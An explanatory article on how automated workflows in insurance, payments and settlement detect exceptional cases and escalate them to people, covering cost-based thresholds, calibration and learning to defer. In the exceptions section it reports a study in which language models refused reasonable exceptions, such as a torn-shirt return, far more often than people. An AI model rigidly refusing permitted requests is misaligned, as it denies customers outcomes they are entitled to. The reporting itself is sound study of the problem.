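# Designing automated workflows so that exceptional cases reach a human

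## What is an exceptional case, and how does it reach a person?

An automated workflow is a series of steps that software carries out on each case it receives, such as an insurance claim, a payment, a benefit application or a prescription. Most cases are routine, and software handles them cheaply. An exceptional case, or exception, is one that the workflow's usual rule or learned pattern cannot reliably handle, or that policy reserves for a person. Escalation means passing such a case, or a question about it, from the software to a person. Designers therefore have to work out how to recognise exceptions among many routine cases and how to get them to someone who can deal with them.

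A small insurance claim shows how both can go wrong. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for spoiled food. In the company's example, a storm cuts the power to a home in Adelaide for 20 hours, and the customer claims AUD 250 for spoiled food. Seven AI agents, each with one task, process the claim. A planner starts the work and a cyber agent oversees data security. Other agents check that the policy covers spoilage in severe weather, confirm that there was a storm, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. An audit agent then summarises the results for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The agents finish their work in less than five minutes.

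The same claim becomes an exception if the customer also uploaded a repair invoice showing that the refrigerator broke down two days before the storm. The policy still covers storm spoilage, the weather records still show a storm, nothing suggests fraud, and AUD 250 is still an ordinary amount. Every check passes, yet the storm probably did not spoil the food. Whether anyone notices depends on whether the summary mentions the invoice. If it doesn't, the employee sees no problem and approves the payment, so the exception never reaches a person even though a person took part in the decision.

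### Four kinds of automation

Straight-through processing (STP) means completing a transaction or claim from start to finish with no human step. The STP rate is the share of cases that a system completes this way. *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers* (Agostinelli, Marrella and Mecella, 2020) traces interest in STP to the financial industry of the mid-1990s, where it was meant to spare employees from entering the same information repeatedly.

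Robotic process automation (RPA) software carries out office tasks by following a script, clicking and typing in existing applications as an employee would. Developers often build the script by recording someone at work. Because a recording tends to capture the "happy path", the run in which nothing goes wrong, Laakmann, Ciftci and Janiesch (2025) warn in *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* that RPA may overlook exceptional cases.

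Clinical decision support software gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or advice, often as alerts while they place an order. For example, a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a known allergy to it may see a warning. Here a person is already making the decision, and the difficulty is interrupting them at the right moments.

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as querying a database or issuing a refund. It can work with free text that would stop a scripted robot, but it can also misread that text and act on the error. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a group of such agents that underwrite commercial property insurance, which involves assessing a risk, pricing it and analysing the cover.

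### Exceptions are common

Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, defined exceptions as cases that computer systems cannot process correctly without manual intervention, which is broader than errors. At a large American electronics manufacturer that processed about 100,000 orders a year, they found that exceptions were not the rare accidents the word suggests. They interviewed staff, watched them work for eight days and went through records of about 1,000 orders.

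The firm had intended the process to run with limited human help, but it employed 100 people to check and repair orders. Every order needed some manual intervention. For instance, the scheduling software assigned only a month, so someone had to choose the week. Even so, 8% of orders, or about 8,000 a year, left the process with an exception that nobody had caught. Most of these surfaced in the factory, and others at the customer's site as late deliveries or products that did not work.

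Some of the exceptions came from mistakes, some from software that no longer matched the company, and others from a conflict between departments. Salespeople had targets to meet, so they submitted "soft" orders with details missing, and the factory had reason to accept them when it was short of work. Management responded by building the official policy of accepting only complete orders into the software. The exceptions continued, but they became slower and more expensive to handle. These percentages come from one firm more than thirty years ago and will not apply to a modern insurer. It is probably still true, though, that better software cannot remove an exception that two departments both have reasons to create.

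### Five kinds of exception

Two programs at that firm also show why it matters whether an exception produces a signal or is silent. The configuration program, which worked out how the ordered components fitted together, handled 98% of orders correctly. For the other 2%, it stopped and gave technicians the reason. The sourcing program, which assigned components to factories, was out of date but still returned a factory for every component, so staff had to read every line of every order to find the wrong assignments.

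Incomplete or malformed input usually produces a signal if someone has written a check for it. The underwriting system in *Governing the Edge* compares each agent's output with a fixed template before other agents can use it. Without such a check, a bad intermediate result can pass through risk assessment, pricing and coverage analysis before anyone notices. But the check covers only format, so if an agent misreads a building's value and records it in the correct format, the error passes. Missing information can be just as hard to spot. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) places the harder cases among those with derived quantities, missing facts or doubt about whether the evidence is sufficient. Even a fully completed form can leave that doubt.

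When valid input matches no rule, the program produces a signal if it has a branch for "no match". RPA tools can have such a branch. Agostinelli and colleagues note that robots can escalate to a human supervisor when the rules contain no suitable response. There is no signal if the program falls back on a default, or if an old rule happens to match a case its author never had in mind. The latter is roughly what went wrong with the sourcing program.

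Input unlike past data usually raises no error. A statistical model trained on veterinary invoices for cats and dogs will also return a score for an invoice for a parrot, or for a blurred photograph of a restaurant bill. The score may not show that it has no basis, so designers have to add a separate test of how far the input lies from the training data.

The refrigerator claim is an even harder kind of case, in which the input fits the pattern but contains a decisive unusual fact. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem. A formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula leaves out. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* says that Meehl, the psychologist who devised the example, thought mental health professionals rarely have information as clear as a broken leg and so should rarely overrule a valid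 formula. A workflow that escalates on every vague hunch would lose accuracy as well as time.

Such facts fairly often lead current language models to the wrong judgment. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on pairs of insurance claim files. The second file in each pair changes selected facts so that one judgment reverses, and leaves unrelated evidence the same. The models had to judge whether the claim was eligible, what caused the loss, and what the policy covered. When a model had answered one of these questions correctly for the first file and the changed facts called for a different answer, it got the second file wrong 29% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. All six models did worst on what happened and what caused the loss, which is the refrigerator question. They answered it correctly 70% to 76% of the time, while human claims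 experts who judged a sample of the files averaged 98%. A language model wrote the files from real claim materials and rules, so real claims may be easier or harder.

Sometimes the software has the unusual fact and applies the policy anyway. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 303 people and various models from 2024 and 2025 about a shop that takes back shirts only in their original condition. A customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. Of the people, 72.7% would process the return, while the models refused the vast majority of the time. The gap appeared in most of the study's scenarios, including one in which a friend's bag of flour cost one cent more than the agreed limit.

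In another scenario, 79.1% of people approved welfare benefits for a family earning one dollar above the income threshold, which a real caseworker may have no power to do. Participants also disagreed about every one of these cases, so making the models more lenient is not clearly the right fix. When reasonable people disagree about whether a rule should bend, and the only choices are to grant or refuse, the missing option seems to be asking someone with authority.

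Finally, policy reserves some ordinary cases for a person because the stakes are high, even though the software might well get them right. These are the easiest to detect, since a simple rule about the amount or type of action will find them. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the insurer sends potential rejections of Australian food claims to experienced claims handlers. Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, the American insurer's annual report for 2025, describes a claims bot that likewise hands over any claim it is not authorised to settle.

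### From detection to decision

Much of the engineering work on exceptions leaves out the silent ones, which the system doesn't detect. *Workflow Exception Patterns* (Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, 2006) assumes that an exception is a distinct event that the system can detect immediately, and lists five types: a task fails, a deadline passes, a person or piece of data is unavailable, a signal arrives from outside, or the case breaks a constraint. The refrigerator claim triggers none of these unless someone has already written a constraint that it breaks.

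Their framework is thorough about the events that a system does detect. It separates three choices. The system has 15 options for the task itself, such as restarting it or giving it to someone else. It can then carry on with the rest of the case, cancel it, or cancel work across all cases of the same process. Finally, it can leave the event's effects alone, undo them, or compensate for them. These choices combine into 135 possible patterns (15 × 3 × 3), though not all of them suit every type of event. In one example, a warehouse worker misses the deadline for collecting an order. The system reassigns the task, checks whether the goods can still leave within 48 hours, credits the customer's account if they can't, and restarts the task with the new worker.

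*SHIELDA* (2025) extends this kind of catalogue to language-model agents, with 36 exceptions drawn from the literature. Some, such as a failed tool call, resemble those in the older list, but others, such as contradictory reasoning, can occur without an error message.

An exception is handled well only if five steps all succeed. The system must detect the case, stop the automatic action, and deliver the case to a named person. That person must then decide it, and the result must be fed back into the system. If each of the first four steps works 95% of the time, only about 81 in 100 exceptions end in a proper decision (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

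A warning does little good if the payment goes out anyway, so the workflow also has to halt. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes the halt in its definition of escalation. The system suspends the agent, registers a pending approval, notifies whoever has authority, and resumes only when an answer arrives. In *Governing the Edge*, the layout of the workflow enforces the halt, because a case that fails the compliance check has no path to the later agents. The system repeats the check once with a fuller prompt and sends the case to a person if it fails again. Both are designs, so neither shows how often the halt works in daily use.

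An exceptional case can only reach a person who is available. Lemonade reports that its software checks each claims expert's specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule before assigning a claim. Russell and colleagues examined eight older commercial workflow systems and process languages and found that none provided exception handling for an unavailable person or resource, so a case could sit with an employee who had gone on holiday.

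The person then needs enough information to decide. At the electronics manufacturer, expert order processors handled 1.5 times as many orders as novices, partly because some necessary information, such as the list of important customers, existed only in the experts' heads. People also made their own errors, occasionally replacing one wrong factory with another.

Feedback is the easiest step for organisations to neglect, because the case is already closed. Strong and Miller observed that once staff had a workaround, repairing the software became less urgent, and the people who maintained it might never hear of the problem. News of repairs could also fail to change what staff did, and they kept making special checks on orders from one sales region after the region had fixed its problems. DiSorbo and colleagues found that models came closer to human judgment when trained on people's explanations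 than when trained on yes-or-no decisions alone. With OpenAI's models, 50 explained examples were enough to improve decisions in unrelated scenarios. Reviewers therefore have a good reason to record why a claim failed as well as the fact that it did.

### Two errors, and a rate that hides one of them

Any case is either exceptional or routine, and the system either escalates it or completes it alone. That gives four outcomes.

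| | Exceptional case | Routine case |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated to a person | Correct escalation | Unnecessary escalation |
| Completed without a person | Missed exception | Correct automation |

A missed exception is an exceptional case that the system completed without a person. An unnecessary escalation is a case that the system sent to a person but would have handled correctly itself. Cases that policy reserves for a person count as exceptional here, even if the system would have handled them correctly. Missed exceptions harm the people affected by the decision, while unnecessary escalations use up reviewers' time. How uncertain a case should be before it goes to a person depends on how serious each error is.

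The STP rate does not distinguish between the two. Take two workflows that each receive 1,000 claims, of which 100 are exceptional.

| | Workflow A | Workflow B |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions escalated | 90 | 30 |
| Routine claims escalated | 60 | 120 |
| Routine claims completed | 840 | 780 |
| Exceptions missed | 10 | 70 |
| STP rate | 85% | 85% |

Both workflows send 150 claims to people and complete 850, but B misses seven times as many exceptions. Twice as much of its reviewers' effort also goes to routine claims. For example, B might be escalating every claim above a certain amount when most of the exceptions are small.

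The same limitation applies to the rates that insurers publish. Lemonade automated roughly 55% of its claims as of December 2025, and Allianz fully automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims that year. These figures measure how much work the software took over. To learn how many of those claims were exceptions, someone would have to re-examine a sample and check more than the amount paid, because *InsClaimBench* found correct payouts that rested on wrong intermediate judgments.

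A low STP rate doesn't guarantee safety either. At the electronics manufacturer, people worked on every order, so the STP rate was zero, but 8% of orders still went out with an uncaught exception. An order could contain several exceptions, and an employee who dealt with one could overlook another. When an order has several exceptions, the table needs an entry for each.

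## How uncertain must a case be before a person should see it?

Missed exceptions and unnecessary escalations rarely cost the same. A wrong payment might cost hundreds of dollars to correct, while a review takes a few minutes of someone's time. An organisation that can estimate both costs can work out how high its software's confidence score should be before a case skips human review.

### The basic rule

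Suppose that software has decided a case and estimates that its decision has a probability p of being correct. Call the cost of a wrong automatic action c_w and the cost of a review c_l. If the software acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it escalates to a reviewer who is always right, the cost is simply c_l. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

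A person should review a case when the software's confidence falls below the escalation threshold, which is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $10 and a wrong payment costs $200, the threshold is 1 − 10/200, or 95%. At 90% confidence, a claim has an expected error cost of $20, so it is worth a $10 review. At 97%, the expected error cost is $6, so the software should pay the claim without a review.

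Under this rule, most reviews find nothing wrong. Nine out of ten claims at 90% confidence would have been correct without review, but reviewing all ten is still worthwhile because one error costs as much as 20 reviews.

The idea comes from early work on character recognition. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a recognition system should decline to classify an input (the "reject option") and how its error rate relates to the share of inputs it declines. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, state the rule for language-model agents in the form given above and prove that its threshold has the lowest expected cost if the probabilities are accurate. They also found that the thresholds language models use in practice vary widely, which a later section covers.

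### Reviewers make mistakes too

If the reviewer is wrong in a share e of cases, and those mistakes cost as much as the software's, escalating costs c_l + e × c_w. The threshold falls to

1 − c_l/c_w − e.

If the reviewer errs 4% of the time, the confidence threshold for escalation drops from 95% to 91%. At 91% confidence, escalating costs $10 for the review plus $8 in expected reviewer errors, and acting without review also costs $18 in expected errors (9% of $200). In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives an equivalent formula for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one.

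A reviewer can also make the results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that escalation raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software on the escalated cases. The study's software used weather and river-flow data to judge whether the Columbia River was warm enough to harm salmon, and it was right on 92.7% of days. Because the researchers treated a missed warm day as a very serious error, the software escalated 44% of days, and it would have been right on 93% of those. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time therefore lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

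### When the confidence figure is wrong

The rule depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose the software overstates its accuracy by five points, so that claims it rates at 95% are correct only 90% of the time. With the threshold at 95%, it will pay every claim whose true probability of being correct is above 90%, including those between 90% and 95% that it should have escalated. Each of those has an expected error cost of between $10 and $20, while a review costs $10.

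DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the general result that overstating accuracy by m points lowers the effective threshold by m points, and that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Understating accuracy can cause as much trouble when the threshold is high. If the software understates its accuracy by five points, a claim that is 99% likely to be correct is rated 94%, falls below the 95% threshold, and goes to a person. Reviewers would then see nearly every claim.

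Good calibration on average isn't enough either. Software could overstate its accuracy on storm claims, understate it on theft claims, and look well calibrated overall. It could also rate every claim at 90% and be right 90% of the time, which is perfect calibration but doesn't help anyone choose which claims to review. Shaikh recommends the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). It penalises both poor calibration and estimates that fail to separate good cases from bad ones.

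The worst cases are those in which the software is confidently wrong. Shaikh simulated a system in which some of the weaker model's failures produced the same signals as its successes. When 30% of the failures were of this kind, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A manager who watched only the escalation rate might have thought the system was improving. The simulation used invented signals, and the size of the effect will differ elsewhere. But moving the threshold can't separate these failures from successes, because both produce the same signals.

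### Different errors need different thresholds

So far every error has cost $200. In public benefits, a wrongful approval costs the agency money it may recover, while a wrongful denial can leave a family unable to pay the rent. Suppose a review costs $10, a wrongful approval $100 and a wrongful denial $1,000. With a perfect reviewer, the formula gives a confidence threshold of 90% for approvals and 99% for denials. The software should therefore approve applicants who are at least 90% likely to be eligible, deny those who are at most 1% likely, and send the rest to a caseworker.

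A single threshold of 95% would send too few denials and too many approvals to a caseworker. The software would deny applicants with a 4% chance of being eligible without review, at an expected cost of $40 each. It would also send a caseworker the approvals it was 92% sure of, although their expected error cost is only $8 each.

In the Columbia River study, Yu and colleagues weighted the two errors even more unequally, treating a missed warm day as being as bad as 100 reviews and a false alarm as bad as three. The software then had to be 99% sure to call a day safe but only about 67% sure to call it too warm. These weights were illustrative, not measured. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, gave another reason to use separate thresholds. They showed that when the probability estimates contain errors, a single threshold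 is no longer optimal and a threshold for each class gives a better trade-off.

Irreversible errors need an even higher threshold. A mistaken transfer might cost $200 to fix if the bank can recall it. If the bank can't recall a $20,000 transfer, the threshold becomes 1 − 10/20,000, or 99.95%. It is hard to know whether software is that reliable, because it would have to complete about 6,000 test cases without an error before anyone could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1 in 2,000.

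Yu and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They trained a second model on 1,195 past days to predict when the first would be wrong. It ranked the errors slightly better than the first model's own confidence did, but using it led to a greater burden, equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day instead of 0.416, probably because 1,195 days are too few to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk. For irreversible actions, it is often simpler to have a person always decide.

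### Learning to defer

The formula so far gives the reviewer the same error rate on every case, but people are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of software that detects melanoma but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. The basic rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less reliable on them, it may be better for the software to decide.

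Suppose the software is right about such cases 70% of the time and the doctor 60%. With the doctor's average error rate of 4% and the same costs as before, the threshold is 91%, so the case goes to the doctor. With the doctor's 40% error rate on this kind of case, the threshold is 55%, so the software keeps it. Neither outcome is good. A hospital would presumably want a biopsy or a specialist, but this calculation only allows a choice between the software and the doctor.

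Learning to defer means training the software to make this comparison itself. The training data include the correct answer and the person's decision for each case. The software's penalty depends on its own error when it decides a case and on the person's error when it defers, sometimes with an added penalty for the review. It learns which kinds of case the person handles better. Madras and colleagues prove that the older reject option is a special case of this method, in which the person does equally well on everything.

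In one experiment, software predicted whether defendants would reoffend and could defer to a simulated decision-maker. The researchers made the decision-maker less reliable for younger defendants, and the software learned to defer less often on that group. The best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate than the software.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, added "defer" to an ordinary classifier as one more possible answer. If reviews are free and all errors are equally serious, the best policy is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the software. They tested the method on small photographs in ten categories, and simulated a person by drawing from labels that crowdworkers had given. The simulated person alone was right 95.2% of the time.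 The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, and the software labelled about half the photographs by itself. An earlier method, which estimates the software's confidence and the person's separately and then compares them, reached 95.1%.

Accuracy improves only slightly, but people have much less work to do. The main obstacle is that an organisation needs records of what its reviewers decided in cases where it also knows the right answer, and those records go out of date when the reviewers change.

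### When there are too few reviewers

An organisation may not have enough reviewers for every case below the threshold. It then makes sense to rank cases by the expected benefit of a review, which is

(1 − p − e) × c_w − c_l.

This is the expected cost of the software's errors, minus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors, minus the cost of the review. Take three claims and a $10 review:

| | Software correct | Reviewer wrong | Cost of an error | Benefit of review |
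|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 60% | 4% | $50 | $8 |
| Claim B | 90% | 4% | $2,000 | $110 |
| Claim C | 55% | 45% | $500 | −$10 |

The reviewer should take B first, although the software is most confident about it, and then A. C is the most uncertain claim, but the reviewer should leave it alone unless someone can get more information, because a review would achieve nothing. Yu and colleagues prove that working down a list ordered this way minimises cost for any given number of reviews. Each further review saves no more than the one before, and the reviewer should stop when the benefit reaches zero.

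When reviewers have limited capacity, a workflow may need to cap the share of cases the classifier declines to decide. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow worked out the best rule for such a cap in 1957. The burden of reviewing another case also changes from hour to hour with a real team. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for escalation depend on how busy the experts are, which matters once a backlog forms.

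Ranking cases can improve results even when the software is better than people on average. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied retinal photographs that doctors check for diabetic eye disease. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%, and an algorithm that handled every photograph had an error rate of 4%. Dividing the photographs between the doctors and the algorithm reduced the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, and leaving those to it meant that several doctors could look at the harder ones.

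Raghu and colleagues also considered counting the algorithm's errors more heavily, for instance because they may be harder to spot and correct. Even when those errors counted heavily, the algorithm could still handle the photographs on which it made no errors without a person.

A review has no direct value if it leaves the action unchanged. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) compared ways of choosing cases for review, using a chest X-ray classifier and five radiologists who had read the same 500 images. When 20% of cases could be reviewed and both kinds of error counted equally, ranking cases by the expected benefit of review raised accuracy by 16.4 percentage points, compared with 14.4 for ranking by the classifier's uncertainty.

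They then counted a false alarm as five times as bad as a missed finding, and the value of review almost disappeared. The system treated a finding as present only if its estimated probability was at least 83%, and one radiologist's opinion seldom moved the estimate across that threshold. Even among the tenth of cases where the radiologist disagreed most with the classifier, the radiologist's answer would have changed the action only about 3% of the time. Those reviews might still help someone find faults in the classifier, but the calculation does not include that benefit.

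Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, also consider whether the reviewer can fix the error. They made a set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. When they ranked the answers by risk alone, almost all of the 144 selected were wrong, but the available evidence could directly correct only about 43 of them. Ranking by risk, ease of repair and impact together raised that number to about 102.

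However, the second list left more of the serious errors unreviewed, and in the run where errors were broken down by type, it missed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. The main measure also gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer that nobody could repair. In a payment workflow, stopping a bad payment is valuable even if the reviewer can't work out the right amount, so ease of repair should probably count for less there.

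### Unknown costs and other people's costs

All of this assumes that someone knows the costs. A rough estimate is enough, since halving or doubling the $200 error cost moves the basic threshold only to 90% or 97.5%. But sometimes nobody has even a rough estimate, or the two costs are in different units, such as minutes of staff time and harm to a patient.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, describe two ways to avoid setting a cost for review. An organisation can set a maximum error rate for the cases the software completes and automate as many cases as that limit allows. Or it can fix the share of cases to automate, which amounts to an STP target, and minimise the error rate among them. They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of policy as the cost-based rule, with a cut-off on each case's risk.

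A workflow can stay within a limit on its average error rate and still complete cases that a person should have reviewed. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the software completes 900 claims with a 1% risk of error and 100 claims with a 20% risk. It makes about 29 errors in 1,000 claims, or 2.9%. But if each error costs $200, each of the 100 riskier claims has an expected error cost of $40 and should have had a $10 review.

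A manager can also work backwards from a threshold to the cost of an error it implies. If the reviewer is perfect, a threshold of 80% makes sense only if an error costs five times as much as a review, and one of 99% only if it costs 100 times as much. A manager who can't estimate the cost of an error may still be able to tell that it is more than five times the cost of a review.

A more serious problem arises when the cost falls on someone outside the organisation. Imagine an insurer that wrongly denies a $250 claim. One customer in ten complains and gets the money, and handling the complaint costs the insurer $50. The insurer's average cost is $5, which is less than a $10 review, so if it counts only its own costs, it should never review a denial. Customers lose $225 on average, and adding that to the cost of an error raises the threshold from zero to about 96%. The result therefore depends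 on whose losses are counted. Sending every potential rejection to a person, as Allianz does for its Australian food claims, makes the calculation unnecessary.

Shah and colleagues warn that if the costs are wrong or in dispute, ranking by benefit can take reviews away from whole groups of people, and they recommend checking which groups lose out. Escalation can also widen an existing gap in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested software that flagged hateful or offensive tweets, and its rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for their simulated reviewer, but it grew to 45 points when they combined the software and the reviewer by comparing confidence scores.

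### Unfamiliar cases

The rule doesn't help when the probability is meaningless. In the refrigerator claim, software that ignores the repair invoice might be 98% confident that the storm spoiled the food. That clears any reasonable threshold, so the claim is approved without a person seeing it.

Yu and colleagues applied their Columbia River software to ten other river stations without retraining it. Depending on the station, the software was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but a rule based on its confidence escalated only 8% to 36% of them.

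They also tried a safeguard that set the risk of error to at least 50% whenever a day's data lay too far from the training data. It flagged every day at every station, so a person had to review everything. With a perfect reviewer and unlimited capacity, this was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the number of reviews, because flagging every day did not show which days to review first.

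A later section discusses how to recognise unfamiliar input. An organisation can also wait to trust a score until it has checked how accurate similar scores have been. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a fraud system in which automation within a range of scores depends on the results of randomised audits. Cases without that evidence stay with analysts, even when the score indicates high confidence.

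## How do payment, settlement and insurance systems separate routine cases from exceptions?

Much of the financial industry finds exceptions without a confidence score. Securities settlement, the exchange of a buyer's money for a seller's shares, relies on comparing the two sides' records of the same trade. An insurer usually has only the customer's account of what happened, so it runs a series of checks on each claim.

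### A securities trade

Suppose a fund manager in Paris buys 5,000 shares at €30 through a broker. The manager sends an allocation, which names the fund that will receive the shares, and the broker sends a confirmation with its own version of the trade details. A central matching service compares the two. If they agree, both sides' settlement instructions go to a central securities depository, which records who owns the shares. The depository matches the instructions again and exchanges the shares for the money on the settlement date.

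*Measures to prevent settlement fails*, a chapter of EU settlement law that the UK has kept, lists the fields that the depository must compare, including the trade date, the settlement date, the security's identification number, the number of shares, the amount of money and the identity of each side. Only the amount of money may differ, by up to €2 on trades of up to €100,000 and by up to €25 on larger ones. If the manager's record shows €150,000 and the broker's shows €150,015, the trade still matches, but a gap of €40 would prevent a match. This tolerance is a simple form of the previous section's cost comparison, because finding out who is right about €15 would probably cost more than €15.

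The instructions also need account details. Firms store these as standing settlement instructions in a shared database, and software adds them to each trade. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which runs the main American settlement systems, holds more than 17 million standing instructions. According to DTCC's *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”) Annual Report* for 2025, its database automatically supplied the details for over 89% of investment managers' allocations. This saves typing and prevents many mistakes, but an out-of-date instruction affects every trade that uses it until someone corrects it.

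A trade goes into an exception queue when the two sides' records of it don't match. This often happens with mortgage-backed securities traded before the exact bonds are specified. DTCC explains that many brokers leave accrued interest out of their records of these trades, while investment managers include it. An employee at either firm can then amend, reject or cancel the trade, or send the other side a query. UK rules require depositories to offer an alert within an hour of the first failed match, or immediately if fewer than five hours remain before the cut-off.

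Matching finds disagreements between records, so it misses an error that appears in both. If a manager meant to buy 500 shares but ordered 5,000, both records show 5,000 and the trade goes through.

The UK rules also require depositories to process every instruction automatically. A depository that intervenes by hand must give the regulator its reason within 30 days, unless it has reported the same reason before. The regulator can then rule that the reason doesn't justify intervening again. These reports give the regulator a list of where the automation falls short, which many organisations lack for their own workflows.

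### An insurance claim

Suppose a customer claims $800 for a stolen bicycle. The insurer's software first checks that the claim includes a policy number, a date, a receipt and a police reference. If the receipt is missing, the software can ask the customer for it without involving an employee.

The software then checks the coverage rules. The policy must have been in force on the day of the theft, it must cover theft away from home, and the bicycle must be worth less than the limit for a single item. The software subtracts the customer's $100 share of the loss, which leaves $700 to pay. It then compares the $700 with a value limit, say $1,000. Every claim above that limit goes to an adjuster, an employee who investigates and settles claims.

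Finally, a statistical model gives the claim a fraud score based on its resemblance to past fraudulent claims. A claim from a customer who bought the policy last week and has reported three thefts this year would score highly. If the score is below the cut-off, the software pays the claim. Otherwise an adjuster or a fraud investigator receives the file, ideally with the reason for the referral.

The threshold formula applies directly only to the fraud score, because it is the one check here that involves a probability.

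### Two designs and an unforeseen case

An insurer can set its software to pay a claim only if it meets every condition on a list, or to pay unless a warning on a list applies. The same fact can be checked either way, with the condition "the policy is in force" or the warning "the policy has lapsed." If the software doesn't have that fact, the first design stops the claim because the condition is unconfirmed, while the second lets it through because no warning appears.

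Suppose bicycle subscriptions become popular after the insurer has written its rules. Customers pay a monthly fee, and the subscription company replaces stolen bicycles. One customer files a claim for a stolen bicycle that she never owned and that the company has already replaced. If the insurer automatically pays only claims that meet set conditions, including a shop receipt, her claim goes to an adjuster because she has only a subscription contract. If the insurer automatically pays any claim that doesn't trigger a warning, she receives $700 because it has no warning about subscriptions.

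| Claim | Conditions-met design | No-warning design |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary theft with a shop receipt | Pays | Pays |
| Second-hand bicycle, with only a bank statement as proof | Sends to an adjuster unnecessarily | Pays correctly |
| Subscription bicycle | Sends to an adjuster | Pays wrongly |
| Valid receipt, but a note says the police have found the bicycle | Pays wrongly | Pays wrongly |
| Any claim while the fraud model is offline | Sends to an adjuster | Pays without a fraud check |

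In a sense, the conditions-met design caught the subscription claim by luck. Nobody had thought of subscriptions, but the claim happened to break a condition that someone had written for another reason. The design does no better when the decisive fact breaks no condition, as with the recovered bicycle or the refrigerator claim in the first section.

The conditions-met design also sends more routine claims to people. For a shop that refunds $5 purchases, the no-warning design may make more sense, because an occasional wrong refund costs less than having staff work through a queue of claims. The conditions-met design seems better when errors are expensive or hard to reverse, as long as there are enough people to handle the referrals.

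DTCC's *CTM™ TARGET 2 SECURITIES* explains that TARGET2-Securities, a settlement platform that many European depositories share, treats blank fields in two ways. If one side fills in an "additional" field and the other leaves it blank, the trade doesn't match. An "optional" field prevents a match only if both sides fill it in and their values conflict.

An operator can also move from one design to the other. DTCC's matching service used to accept trades that didn't state the place of settlement (the depository where the trade would settle). On 6 December 2025 it began issuing a warning for each blank, and it planned to reject such trades from September 2026. It had already revised the timetable once to give clients more time to prepare. At the end of 2025, only 55% of clients filled in the field on all their allocations, so rejecting blanks then would have affected the other 45%.

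### Approving automatically and refusing by hand

In one-sided automation, the software may approve a case but must pass any possible refusal to a person, as in Allianz's rule for potential rejections. This makes sense when a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment. Some laws now restrict automated denials, and a later section covers them.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, of which 900 are valid. On its own, the software would refuse 90 claims, 30 of them valid, and pay the other 910, 40 of them invalid. With one-sided automation, an adjuster reviews the 90 claims the software would refuse. If the adjuster makes no mistakes, the insurer pays the 30 valid ones, but it still pays the 40 invalid claims because nobody reviews approvals. To find such errors, it would have to review a random sample of the claims it was about to pay, as some life insurers do with applications.

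Some customers also lose out without a formal refusal. If the software values a $700 bicycle at $300 and pays that amount, the claim counts as approved and no adjuster sees it. An insurer can catch such cases by treating any payment below the amount claimed as a possible refusal, though that sends many more claims to people. A customer who gives up after the software asks for a receipt for the third time receives nothing, but the claim may never be recorded as a refusal.

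Automating approvals but leaving refusals to staff can also give a manager with a straight-through processing (STP) target an incentive to approve doubtful claims, because doing so saves staff time and helps meet the target.

Settlement works similarly. Under the UK rules, a depository's software can complete a trade, but if the trade fails to settle, the depository must keep trying until it succeeds or both sides agree to cancel. This protects each side from losing a trade without its consent, though the software will still settle a mistaken trade if the two records match.

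### What the published settlement rates count

The best public data on settlement come from annual reports required by Rule 17Ad-27 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Federal Register, 2023). The rule requires central matching services to have policies designed to make straight-through processing (STP) easier and to report each year on their progress. DTCC's reports do not cover the whole market, since DTCC told the SEC during the consultation on the rule that it ran one of three services with the relevant exemption.

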